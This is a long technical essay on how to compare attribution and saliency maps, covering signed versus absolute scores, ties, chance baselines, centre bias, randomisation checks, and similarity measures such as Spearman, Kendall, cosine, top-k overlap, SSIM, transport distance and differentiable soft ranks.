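A study has to state whether it compared signed or absolute scores. Signed scores suit questions about what counted for and against an output, while absolute scores suit questions about which features mattered at all, or what users see in an unsigned heatmap. The phrase "absolute rank correlation" can mean either the correlation of absolute scores or the absolute value of the correlation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it for a randomisation check modelled on that of Adebayo and colleagues, so it probably means the correlation of absolute scores there. Both measures give 1 for a map and its exact negative. When the vertical bar's map of model weights is compared with its own absolute values, the correlation of absolute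 scores is 1, but the absolute value of the correlation is 0.

The study also has to list the features it left out. Sundararajan and Taly's rule for Integrated Gradients, to keep only pixels that differ from the baseline, has the advantage of depending only on the image, not on the attribution scores. Leaving out every feature that is zero in both maps is harder to justify for a method like Grad-CAM. If the maps from two networks are both zero in the sky above a bird, they agree there, and dropping those pixels would hide that agreement. Reporting the correlation with and without those pixels shows how much of it comes from the empty regions.

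For ties, it is enough to name the ranking method and give the share of features, f, that are zero in both maps. A reader can then calculate the rank correlation that non-negative maps would have if they had only these zeros in common, which is 3f/(1 + f + f²).

The rank correlation depends on the maps' resolution because averaging over blocks of pixels removes noise. Suppose that two maps share a pattern that is constant within blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and that each adds its own noise with ten times the variance of the pattern. If the pattern and the noise are normally distributed, the Spearman correlation is about 0.09 between the full maps and 0.96 between the block averages. The higher value describes the maps better if the analyst cares about the blocks, but averaging would remove a pattern finer than the blocks. Enlarging coarse maps by copying each cell doesn't change the correlation,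 because it repeats every rank equally often.

One sentence can state all four choices, for example "Spearman correlation of absolute Integrated Gradients scores, with average ranks for ties, over the pixels that differ from a black baseline, at 28 by 28 pixels".

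## What counts as a high or a low rank correlation

A Spearman correlation of 0.25 can be about as high as the correlation between two people's maps in one task, but lower than the score of a map that ignores the image in another. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, recorded where people looked while they described photographs, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between two people's gaze maps for the same photograph. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected maps of the image regions that people needed to answer a question. Two people's maps had an average correlation of 0.62, and a plain blob in the centre of the image scored 0.46. To interpret a score, the analyst therefore needs to know what unrelated maps of the same kind would score.

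### The spread for unrelated maps

If an analyst shuffles the features of one map, its correlation with another map averages zero, but each shuffle gives a slightly different value. The size of this variation follows from a short derivation. Rescale each map's ranks so that they add up to 0 and their squares add up to 1, and call the results u and v. The correlation ρ is then the sum of uᵢvᵢ. After a random shuffle, vᵢ² averages 1/d, and vᵢvⱼ for two different features averages −1/(d(d − 1)), because the values of v add up to zero. For the same reason, the products uᵢuⱼ over all pairs of different features add up to −1. Squaring ρ and averaging gives

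average of ρ² = 1/d + 1/(d(d − 1)) = 1/(d − 1)

The standard deviation is therefore 1/√(d − 1), with or without ties. It is 0.036 for a handwritten digit of 784 pixels and 0.0045 for a photograph of 50,176 pixels. About 95% of shuffles give a correlation within two standard deviations of zero.

By this standard, a correlation of 0.05 between two maps of a photograph is 11 standard deviations from zero, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻²⁹. But the calculation treats the 50,176 scores as independent, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar scores. A Grad-CAM map enlarged from 7 by 7 has at most 49 independent values, so the standard deviation is at least 1/√48, or 0.14. With a standard deviation of 0.14, a correlation of 0.05 is only about a third of a standard deviation from zero, and the p-value is 0.73.

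### The effective number of features

Brain-imaging researchers have studied this problem closely because their maps are also smooth and have thousands of points. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* that a smooth map carries less information than its number of points suggests. Its effective sample size is smaller, so chance correlations vary more widely.

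For blurred noise, the effective number of features has a simple formula. If both maps have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then

variance of the correlation ≈ (1/d²) × sum over all pairs of pixels i, j of aᵢⱼ × bᵢⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the correlation between pixels i and j across maps of the first kind, and bᵢⱼ is the same correlation for the second kind. Blurring random noise with a Gaussian of standard deviation σ gives pixels a distance h apart a correlation of exp(−h²/4σ²). Summing the products aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ over all pixels j for one pixel i gives about 2πσ², so the maps behave as if they had d/(2πσ²) independent features. The next table applies this to images of 224 by 224 pixels, ignoring the edges.

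| Blur (σ, in pixels) | Effective number of features | Spread of chance correlations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,176 | 0.0045 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 320 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.11 |

NiSpace's *Null map performance*, a benchmark for a software package that compares brain maps, shows how often unrelated maps pass a significance test that ignores their smoothness. It computes Spearman correlations between pairs of unrelated synthetic maps. At a realistic smoothness, the maps have roughly ten effective degrees of freedom, whether they divide the brain into 70 regions or 400. A test that shuffles the regions individually then finds a significant correlation in 60 to 70% of pairs, instead of the intended 5%. This is close to what ten effective values would predict. With 200 regions, shuffling puts the significance threshold at about 0.14, but the correlations have a standard deviation of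 about 0.3, so roughly two-thirds of unrelated pairs exceed the threshold in either direction.

*Regional patterns of human cortex development correlate with underlying neurobiology* says that the size of a correlation between two brain maps is interpretable but an ordinary p-value is not, because the p-value depends on the maps' smoothness and on a rather arbitrary number of points. For attribution maps, even the size of a correlation needs a reference value to be interpretable.

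### Baselines that keep a map's structure

A better baseline keeps the features of the maps that are unrelated to the question and removes the rest. There are several such baselines.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pixels | The set of scores | Smoothness and position |
| Shuffled blocks | Detail within each block | Position and patterns larger than a block |
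| Whole map shifted, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other | Smoothness, except at the seam | Position |
| Map of a different image | Smoothness and any habit of favouring the centre | Whatever is specific to this image |
| Map of the same image from a model with random weights | The image's own influence on the map | What the model learned |

The blocks have to be wider than the distance over which scores stay similar, or the baseline will still be too narrow. Shifting has an equivalent in brain imaging, where researchers project a map onto a sphere, rotate it and project it back. *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* (Bazinet, Liu and Misic, 2025) found that this gave the intended 5% false positive rate for maps created on a sphere. Among maps created on the folded surface of the brain, smoother ones gave more false positives, because the projection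 distorts distances. A flat image needs no projection, but shifting it joins opposite edges that may not match.

Koussis and colleagues instead split a map into patterns from coarse to fine and randomly rotate the patterns within each scale. The equivalent for an ordinary image is to randomise the phases of its Fourier transform. The scores in such surrogates tend towards a bell curve even if the original scores don't follow one. This matters little for Spearman correlation unless the original map has many tied scores.

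Maps from random models are the right baseline for testing whether similarity depends on learning. The plateau of 0.42 for Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits was one such baseline.

These baselines are still needed when correlations are averaged over many images. If chance correlations have a spread of 0.14 for one image, the average over 200 independent images has a spread of 0.01. An average of 0.05 would then be clearly above zero, but it could still come entirely from structure that all the maps share.

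### Centre bias

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, and people tend to look there, so two maps can agree even if neither depends on what the image shows. Das and colleagues measured this effect for neural networks that answer questions about images. They reduced all maps to 14 by 14 cells, ranked the cells and correlated the ranks. They chose rank correlation because a temperature setting can make a network's attention more peaked or more diffuse without changing the order of the regions. Farinhas and colleagues later used Jensen-Shannon divergence for comparisons with the human maps from this study.

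They then repeated the comparison without the human maps that had a positive correlation with a central blob.

| Map compared with the human maps | All human maps | Centre-biased human maps removed |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's map | 0.623 | – |
| Saliency model (predicts gaze without knowing the question) | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Central blob | 0.458 | – |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention Network, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
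| Stacked Attention Network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| Random map | 0.000 | – |

The blob scored far higher than either network, although it used neither the image nor the question. The saliency model's high score also came largely from centre bias, as its correlation with the blob was 0.877. Das and colleagues concluded that the networks did not seem to attend to the same regions as people. They also found it promising that the networks matched people better than the saliency model did once centre bias was discounted.

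Their correction goes too far, however. Every human map that remains has a zero or negative correlation with the blob, so any map that favours the centre now loses points for it. A partial correlation is a fairer correction, because it keeps all the maps and removes only what the blob can predict:

partial correlation = (r_mh − r_mc × r_hc) / √((1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_hc²))

Here m is the model's map, h the human map and c the central blob. Putting the three published averages for the saliency model into the formula gives about 0.22. This value is approximate, because the formula should be applied to each image separately, but it suggests the saliency model predicted something beyond the centre.

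Christian and colleagues used partial Spearman correlations in their gaze study to control for a centre prior, which was the average gaze map for the other 199 images in the set. The table shows the results for the task of describing a photograph. Two people's maps had a correlation of 0.248, which fell to 0.203 with the centre prior held constant.

| Map | Spearman with human gaze | With the centre prior held constant |
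|---|---|---|
| Molmo 7B-D (large vision-language model) | 0.234 | 0.180 |
| Centre prior | 0.233 | −0.005 |
| GBVS (marks locations that differ from the rest of the image) | 0.229 | 0.042 |
| CNN-LSTM (captioning network) | 0.222 | 0.109 |
| ViT-LSTM (captioning network with a different image encoder) | 0.206 | 0.128 |
| Spectral residual (marks statistically unusual parts) | 0.191 | 0.146 |

The first four raw scores are within 0.012 of each other, even though one is for a map that is nearly the same for every image. The correction also reverses the order of the two captioning networks and moves the spectral residual method from last place to second.

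A centre prior has to come from the same task as the maps. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), people favoured the centre both when searching for an object and when viewing an image freely, but the models favoured it only in free viewing. Correcting for the centre can also remove real agreement. Das and colleagues point out that people tend to ask questions about objects in the middle of an image, so a network that attends to the middle may be right to do so.

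### Agreement between people as a yardstick

Many studies divide a model's score by the agreement between people. Christian and colleagues call that agreement an upper bound, and their CNN-LSTM reached 89% of it for describing photographs. But a model can score higher than one person does. *Exploring Human-like Attention Supervision in Visual Question Answering* (2017) trained a network on the maps of Das and colleagues, and the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.668 with people's maps, compared with 0.623 between people.

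This doesn't mean that the network models human attention better than people do. Suppose that each person's map is a common pattern plus a personal part that is unrelated between people. If two people's maps correlate at c, the common pattern correlates at √c with each map, because it contains no personal part. The highest attainable score is then about 0.79 for the maps of Das and colleagues and about 0.50 for the photograph descriptions. By that standard, the CNN-LSTM reached about 45% of the attainable score.

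Ties may lower the human agreement further. Das and colleagues added tiny random numbers to the human maps to order regions with equal scores. If half of the cells were tied in both maps, two identical maps would then have a rank correlation of only 0.875.

A score near the human level also doesn't mean the maps look alike. The CNN-LSTM's attention was almost uniform, as if it covered 195 of 196 patches equally, while human gaze covered the equivalent of about 26. Spearman correlation did not reflect this difference.

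Later networks have come closer to the human maps without training on them. *Weakly Supervised Grounding for VQA in Vision-Language Transformers* (2022) used the same 14 by 14 procedure and narrowed the gap to the network trained on human maps. A closer match to human maps does not necessarily produce better answers, though. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) inspected 100 answers and found that the model Cambrian did well on counting questions while often relying on regions that did not match human intuition.

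### Why noise does well in randomisation checks

A low correlation counts as a pass in a randomisation check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* reports values below 0.5 after randomising the classification layer. It takes these as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", although random noise would have scored even lower.

This follows from the theorem about noise by Binder and colleagues, which assumes that the expected covariance is not negative. Under that assumption, the lowest expected correlation is zero, which is the value for pure noise. They prove a similar result for structural similarity (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch and also has a covariance in its numerator.

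For Spearman correlation, the condition has to apply to the ranks. Ranks can have a negative covariance when the raw scores have a positive one, although Binder and colleagues state that one is non-negative exactly when the other is. For example, the maps (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100) and (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 100) have a Pearson correlation of 0.997 and a Spearman correlation of −0.14. The error doesn't affect the main argument, since noise has an expected correlation of zero by either measure.

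The theorem matters in practice because gradients in common image networks resemble noise. Suppose the underlying signals of two attribution methods both keep a correlation of 0.6 after randomisation. If independent noise makes up 10% of the variance in the first method's maps and 80% in the second's, their scores will be 0.54 and 0.12. The second method appears far more sensitive to the weights, but only because its maps are noisier. The analyst can expose this with a control that alters the input imperceptibly and leaves the network alone. If the noise changes completely, the two methods will score 0.9 and 0.2 on the control. Dividing each randomisation score by its control score gives 0.6 for both.

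Binder and colleagues also tested whether methods that do well in randomisation checks give better explanations. Using three image classifiers and 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest attribution in each photograph and recorded how far the model's score for the class fell. A steep fall means that the score depended on those regions. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the randomisation checks, Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three.

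The occlusion test could also favour maps that simply outline objects, whether or not they reflect the model's weights, because blurring removes edges and texture. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces partly implausible images and that altering regions in other ways would give different results. They also scored their randomisation runs with SSIM and squared error, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same reversal occurs with Spearman correlation.

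Their squared-error results fit the noise explanation but do not prove it. After they rescaled each map to an average squared score of 1, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients had an error close to 2. Two uncorrelated maps that average zero would have an error of exactly 2, but they could be uncorrelated because the maps are noisy or because randomisation erased a real signal.

A map may also stay similar after randomisation because it is faithful. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly related to the original ones, and the LRP maps hardly changed. Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. If one group of neurons is at least ten times as active as another group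 of the same size, and its total contribution is positive, then by their second theorem the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more.

For these reasons, Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation affects the map. If two methods pass, the one with the lower score is not necessarily better.

### Maps that are slightly out of place

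Small differences in position can also cause low scores, because Spearman correlation doesn't account for which pixels are neighbours. For noise blurred with σ = 2, shifting a copy by eight pixels lowers its correlation with the original to about 0.02, though most viewers would barely notice the shift in an image 224 pixels wide. With σ = 10, the same shift would lower the correlation only to 0.84.

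This may be part of the reason why blurring the models' maps raised every score in the study by Christian and colleagues, by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points of the human level. Blurring also made the maps smoother, like the gaze maps. But it makes chance agreement more likely. Increasing σ from 2 to 10 in both maps makes chance correlations spread five times as widely, so an analyst who blurs the maps has to blur the baseline in the same way.

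## Pearson, cosine, Kendall, top-k overlap, SSIM and transport distance

In the next table, map B keeps map A's order but is flatter, C reverses A's three smallest shares, and D swaps the two largest. D is closer to A than C is under Spearman correlation, but C is closer under KL divergence. Other measures give one result or the other, mostly depending on whether they use the order of the scores or their sizes.

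| Similarity to A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 1 | 0.771 | 0.943 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.600 | 0.867 |
| Pearson | 0.890 | 0.971 | 0.629 |
| Cosine | 0.925 | 0.985 | 0.813 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KL from A (lower is closer) | 0.110 | 0.146 | 0.173 |

Kendall's tau, like Spearman, ranks C as the worst match. Pearson and cosine rank C as the best match, ahead of B, because C differs from A only in three features that hold 13% of the total. Top-2 overlap is the same for every map because they all have the same top two features. With k = 1, D would score 0 and the others 1.

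### Pearson correlation and cosine similarity

Cosine similarity treats each map as an arrow in d-dimensional space and measures the angle between the two arrows:

cosine = sum of aᵢbᵢ / (√(sum of aᵢ²) × √(sum of bᵢ²))

Pearson correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each map's mean from its scores. Neither depends on a map's overall scale, but adding a constant to every score changes the cosine. Both take the sign of the attributions into account, so a map and its negative score −1 on both. They need one pass over the features and no sorting. The review by Dembinsky and colleagues also lists normalised cross-correlation, which is usually another name for one of these two.

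Large scores dominate both measures because their formulas multiply scores together. In map A, the top feature accounts for half of the total but 75% of the sum of squares.

Cosine ignores differences in overall size, so some researchers also measure distance. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, checks whether its attributions stay the same when it recomputes them with different numbers of samples. It requires a cosine of at least 0.99, a Euclidean distance of at most 10% of the second map's length, a rank correlation of at least 0.95 over the tokens, and an overlap of at least 0.80 among the top three tokens. The cosine requirement is redundant, because a distance of at most 10% limits the sine of the angle between the maps to 0.1, which keeps the cosine above about 0.995. The paper describes the thresholds as working choices for its own experiments.

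Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, object that Pearson correlation is unstable when a map's scores are nearly equal, because a tiny change can move it from 1 to −1. This is true. The maps (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) have a Pearson correlation of −1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9999. But Kendall's tau, which Wang and Kong want to keep high, is also −1 for these maps. Cosine similarity is stable here only because it hardly responds to differences between features when all the scores are large and similar.

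### Cosine similarity in high dimension

A common objection to cosine, similar to the one against KL divergence, is that it is unsuitable in high dimensions, where random vectors are nearly orthogonal and so have a cosine close to 0. Manna and Sett (2024) raise this objection in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*. They instead used Kendall's tau to compare attribution maps from chest X-ray classifiers trained with and without differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide the contribution of any one patient.

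The premise is correct for signed maps. The cosine between a fixed map and one pointing in a random direction averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, by nearly the same derivation that gives 1/√(d − 1) for Spearman. The standard deviation of Kendall's tau is about two thirds as large.

| Spread of chance values, unrelated signed maps | 784 features | 50,176 features |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.036 | 0.0045 |
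| Spearman | 0.036 | 0.0045 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.024 | 0.0030 |

A measure should give unrelated maps a score close to 0, because related maps then stand out. Cosine's near-zero scores for unrelated maps in high dimensions are therefore not a reason to reject it. Related maps do not become orthogonal as d grows. If two signed maps share a signal and each adds independent noise with the same variance as the signal, their cosine is about 0.5 in any dimension. Kendall's tau gives unrelated maps scores even closer to 0, so the same objection would apply more strongly to it. Scores from all three measures spread more widely when the maps are smooth.

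Cosine does have a problem with non-negative maps, and it is the opposite one. Suppose that the scores in two unrelated maps have mean m and variance s². The products aᵢbᵢ average m² and the squares average m² + s², so for large d

cosine ≈ m² / (m² + s²)

For Gamma-distributed scores of shape k, m²/s² equals k, so two unrelated maps have a chance cosine of k/(k + 1). This is 0.09 for sparse maps with k = 0.1, 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.91 for flat maps with k = 10. If two unrelated maps have normally distributed scores with mean 0, taking absolute values raises their cosine from 0 to 2/π, or 0.64. The cosine gets closer to these values as the number of features grows.

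Manna and Sett compared only pixels with positive scores, where even unrelated maps have a cosine similarity well above 0. Subtracting each map's mean before computing the cosine gives Pearson correlation, which is about 0 for unrelated maps. Rescaling the cosine so that chance similarity becomes 0 and identical maps still score 1 gives the same result if both maps have the same ratio of mean to standard deviation.

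Their findings do not depend on this argument. The average tau between maps from private and ordinary models never exceeded 0.32, which they considered too low for one map to substitute for the other. They had first checked whether scores had the same sign in both maps. Integrated Gradients failed this check, with different signs at more than 45% of the pixels, compared with the 50% expected for two unrelated maps with equally many positive and negative scores.

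### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau compares features two at a time. A pair is concordant if both maps put its two features in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (d(d − 1)/2)

Six features form 15 pairs. Map C reverses the order of three features, which makes three pairs discordant, so τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6. Kendall's τ is easier to interpret than Spearman's coefficient because, without ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs in the same order, which is 80% here.

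Kendall's tau is usually closer to 0 than Spearman's correlation for the same maps. If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, a tau of 0.30 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.44, so a threshold for one does not apply to the other.

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses tau for individual explanations and Spearman for overall trends, because tau is more sensitive to local changes of order. The formulas confirm this. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers tau (d + 1)/3 times as much as it lowers Spearman, or about 262 times as much for 784 features. Moving one feature from the top to the bottom lowers the two by similar amounts, 4/d for tau and 6/(d + 1) for Spearman. The extra sensitivity is useful for a table with ten columns, but less so for a map with thousands of nearly equal small scores, where most local changes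 are noise.

Kendall's tau compares pairs of pixels, and a photograph with 50,176 pixels has 1.26 billion pairs. Knight (1966) describes how to count the discordant pairs while sorting, in time proportional to d log d for d pixels. Spearman also needs a sort, so the two measures differ little in running time. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) cites Knight on this point but gives quadratic running time for Kendall's tau as a reason to prefer Spearman for large problems.

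Ties also affect Kendall's tau. The plain formula counts a tied pair as neither concordant nor discordant, so a map with 80% zeros has a tau of only 0.36 with itself. The usual correction, tau-b, divides by the number of untied pairs rather than all pairs. If a fraction f of the features is zero in both maps and the other scores are positive and unrelated, tau-b is 2f/(1 + f). Under the same conditions, the Pearson correlation is fk/(1 + fk) if the nonzero scores follow a Gamma distribution with shape parameter k.

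| Share of features that are zero in both maps | Spearman | Kendall's tau-b | Pearson, k = 1 | Cosine, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The three correlations rise as empty background adds more zeros to the maps, but cosine does not change, because a zero adds nothing to any of its three sums.

### Measures that favour the top of the ranking

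Top-k overlap is the number of features that appear in the top k of both maps, divided by k. It has been common in studies of attacks on explanations since Ghorbani and colleagues used it in 2017. It doesn't depend on the order within the top k, the sizes of the scores or anything below the cut. A feature that drops from rank k to rank k + 1 therefore counts the same as one that drops to last place.

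Unrelated maps have an average overlap of k/d, which can be large. Wang and Kong attacked ordinary networks and measured the overlap between the maps before and after. It was 32% for handwritten digits with k = 100, and 47% for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with k = 1,000. The photographs have 1,024 pixels, and any two sets of 1,000 pixels would overlap by at least 97.6%, so Wang and Kong must have ranked the three colour values of each pixel separately. That gives 3,072 scores and a chance overlap of 33%, compared with 13% for the digits. The measured overlap was therefore 1.4 times chance for the photographs and 2.5 times chance for the digits.

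Zeros raise the overlap expected by chance further. If both maps are zero outside the same 157 pixels, roughly the inked part of a typical digit, the top 100 pixels by absolute score in two unrelated maps overlap by 64% on average. If fewer than k features have non-zero scores, the software fills the remaining places with zero-score features in an arbitrary order.

A second approach keeps the whole ranking but gives important features more weight. Ibrahim and colleagues group explanations of many predictions into a few typical patterns, which requires a distance between any two maps. They divide the absolute scores in each map by their total, then weight each feature by wᵢ, the product of its shares in the two maps. Their weighted Kendall distance sums wᵢwⱼ over all discordant pairs, and their weighted Spearman distance sums wᵢ times the squared difference in rank over all features.

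On the six-feature maps, the weights work as intended. The weighted Spearman distance from A is 0.0064 for C and 0.25 for D, so the swap at the top now increases the distance far more than the reversal at the bottom.

The product has a serious flaw, though, because a feature gets a low weight whenever its share is small in either map. For two features, swapping shares of 0.6 and 0.4 gives a weighted Kendall distance of 0.0576. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.0081, although the second pair of maps differs much more. The maps of the vertical and horizontal bars have a distance of 0, because every weight is 0.

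The paper also describes the weighted Kendall distance as a proper metric, but it violates the triangle inequality when the weights change from pair to pair. For example, the distance from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6) is 0.0576, while the distances from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.9, 0.1) and from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.6) are 0 and 0.0216, which add up to less. Weighting by the average of the two shares would at least keep strong disagreements visible.

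Rank-biased overlap avoids a single cut by averaging the overlap at every depth, with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step:

RBO = (1 − p) × sum over depths n of pⁿ⁻¹ × (overlap of the top n)

The average depth is 1/(1 − p), so p = 0.9 concentrates on roughly the first ten features. If the overlap counts as 1 beyond the last feature, C scores 0.97 against A at p = 0.9 and D scores 0.90. C scores higher than D for every p. Unrelated long rankings score about 1/((1 − p)d), which is 0.013 for 784 features at p = 0.9. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports this measure together with Spearman and Kendall for scores of how much each training document influenced an output. Emphasizing the top makes sense there because few users look beyond the first documents in such a list. In an image, the object may cover thousands of pixels,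 so p would have to be much closer to 1.

### Measures that use position

None of the measures so far depends on which pixels are neighbours. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that this makes explanations look more fragile than they are. If every important pixel moves one place to the left, top-k overlap may drop to almost zero, though a viewer would see the same parts of the image highlighted. They also found that random noise in the image lowered top-k overlap as much as a purpose-built attack did.

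To fix this, they count a top-k pixel as matched if the other map has a top-k pixel within w pixels of it, horizontally and vertically. For one photograph of a flower, the overlap was 0.14 without this tolerance. With w = 2, it was 0.40 or 0.62, depending on which map's pixels they checked against the other.

The tolerant measure has a high chance value, which the paper doesn't report. With w = 3, each top pixel covers a square of 49 pixels. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, 1,000 such squares placed at random cover 1 − (1 − 49/50,176)¹⁰⁰⁰ of the image, or 62%. The next table compares this with the paper's averages for a standard image classifier after random noise.

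| Maps | Exact top-1,000 overlap | Overlap within 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated maps with scattered top pixels (derived) | 0.02 | 0.62 |

When scores are rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect match is 1, Integrated Gradients scores 0.25 without the tolerance and 0.24 with it, so the apparent gain in robustness may come entirely from the larger targets. This calculation assumes that the pixels are scattered. Clustered pixels cover less of the image, which probably explains the low value for layer-wise relevance propagation.

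Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people, and report that 70% of answers agreed with the tolerant measure and 30% with top-k overlap. But they counted three of the four possible answers as agreeing with the tolerant measure: the maps looked the same, both fitted the image although they differed, or the map from the altered image was better. Only a preference for the original map counted as agreeing with top-k overlap. Someone picking among the four at random, with equal chances, would agree with the tolerant measure 75% of the time.

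The argument about small shifts is still a good one for images, but the same paper has a better way to act on it, which is to average each map over small windows before computing Spearman or Kendall. The chance value stays at 0. For windows of 7 by 7 pixels and otherwise independent scores, the spread of chance values rises only from 0.0045 to about 0.02. Neither the argument nor the method applies to tables, whose columns have no meaningful neighbours, or to text, where a high score on the word next to "not" can't stand in for a high score on "not".

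Structural similarity (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It slides a small window over both maps, computes a score in each position, and averages the scores. With means μ₁ and μ₂, variances σ₁² and σ₂², and covariance c inside the window, the score is

(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

The first factor on each line of the fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of pixels. *A Family of Divergence Measures for Evaluating the Reconstruction Quality* (2026) gives the range of SSIM as −1 to 1. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses SSIM for images because they are spatial. It gives the range as 0 to 1, but a negative covariance can make the score negative.

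*Perception-Augmented Databases for Effective Visual Analytics* (2025) makes SSIM its main measure because it stores saliency maps as images. However, a window that is empty in both maps scores exactly 1, so shared background inflates SSIM much as it inflates rank correlation. SSIM's constants are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009, which assume brightness between 0 and 1, so attribution maps need rescaling to that range. If an analyst instead divides each map of 50,176 pixels by its total, the average pixel value is 0.00002, the constants dominate the result, and two unrelated maps with k = 1 score 0.999999.

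SSIM is also sensitive to shifts. It compares the maps pixel by pixel within each window, and when the two means and variances are equal, it is nearly the Pearson correlation. With one window covering the whole image, the vertical bar's map and a copy moved one column to the left have an SSIM of about −0.29, the same as their Spearman correlation.

Earth mover's distance, a form of transport distance, does distinguish near misses from far ones. It treats one map as piles of earth and the other as holes, and finds the least work needed to fill the holes, where work is the amount moved times the distance. If both maps add up to 1, the result is the average distance the earth moves, in pixels. Moving the vertical bar's map by one column gives a distance of 1, and moving it by 20 columns in a wider image gives 20. The attribution scores must be non-negative, so an analyst has to drop the signs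 or compare positive and negative evidence separately.

Transport distance is not very sensitive to fine detail. In the deletion experiment by Bylinskii and colleagues, removing half of the above-average pixels raised the distance only to 0.16, or 3% of the blank map's 6.35, because mass from neighbouring pixels could fill the gaps by moving a short way. Similarly, by a rough calculation, two maps of unrelated pixel noise with k = 1 are only about one pixel apart, even in an image 224 pixels wide. Noisy gradient maps can therefore have a small transport distance whether or not they share any signal.

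Bylinskii and colleagues also point out that the distance favours hedging. Suppose the reference map has three equal spots at the corners of a triangle with sides of 30 pixels. A map that puts everything on one correct spot has a distance of 20, while one that puts everything on the empty centre has a smaller distance of 17.3. That may be an acceptable compromise for predicting gaze, but an explanation that highlights only background should not score better than one that highlights a third of the evidence.

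The main practical obstacle to using transport distance is the amount of computation it requires. The exact calculation considers a flow between every pair of pixels, or 615,000 flows for a handwritten digit and 2.5 billion for a photograph. Researchers usually shrink the maps first or use a faster variant, as Bylinskii and colleagues did.

### Rank measures as training losses

Some researchers want to train a network so that its attribution maps stay the same when the input changes slightly. Training needs a derivative, and ranks do not have a useful one. Raising map A's fourth share from 0.08 to 0.11 changes no rank, so the derivative is zero. When the share passes 0.12, two ranks change abruptly, so the derivative does not exist there.

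In *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020) replace ranks with soft ranks that change gradually with the scores. Each ordering of the numbers 1 to d is a point in d-dimensional space, and these points are the corners of a solid shape. A map's ordinary ranks are one of the corners. Its soft ranks are the point in the shape nearest to its negated scores divided by a softness setting ε.

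For the scores 2.9, 0.1 and 1.2, with rank 1 for the largest, ε = 1 gives soft ranks of exactly 1, 3 and 2, and the derivative is still zero. With ε = 2, the soft ranks are 1.25, 2.65 and 2.10, and raising the first score by 0.1 lowers its soft rank by 0.03. As ε grows, all soft ranks approach their average. Unlike ordinary ranks, soft ranks depend on the scale of the scores. For one family of methods, *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) standardises the scores and squeezes them into the range 0 to 1 so that one setting works for any scale.

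Minimising the squared difference between soft ranks approximates maximising Spearman correlation. Blondel and colleagues tested this on 21 datasets, using a linear model to put labels in the right order. Adding the soft ranks improved the Spearman correlation on 15 datasets, made little difference on four and lowered it on two. *RaCo* (2026) uses such a loss to rank distinctive points consistently in two pictures of the same scene.

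If training can change both maps, a network could shrink all its scores until every soft rank is close to the average. The squared difference would then be near zero whatever the order. *RaCo* has a second loss that discourages this by pulling matched points towards the first rank and unmatched points towards the last. Using the Pearson correlation between the soft ranks instead of the squared difference would also remove the reward for shrinking the scores.

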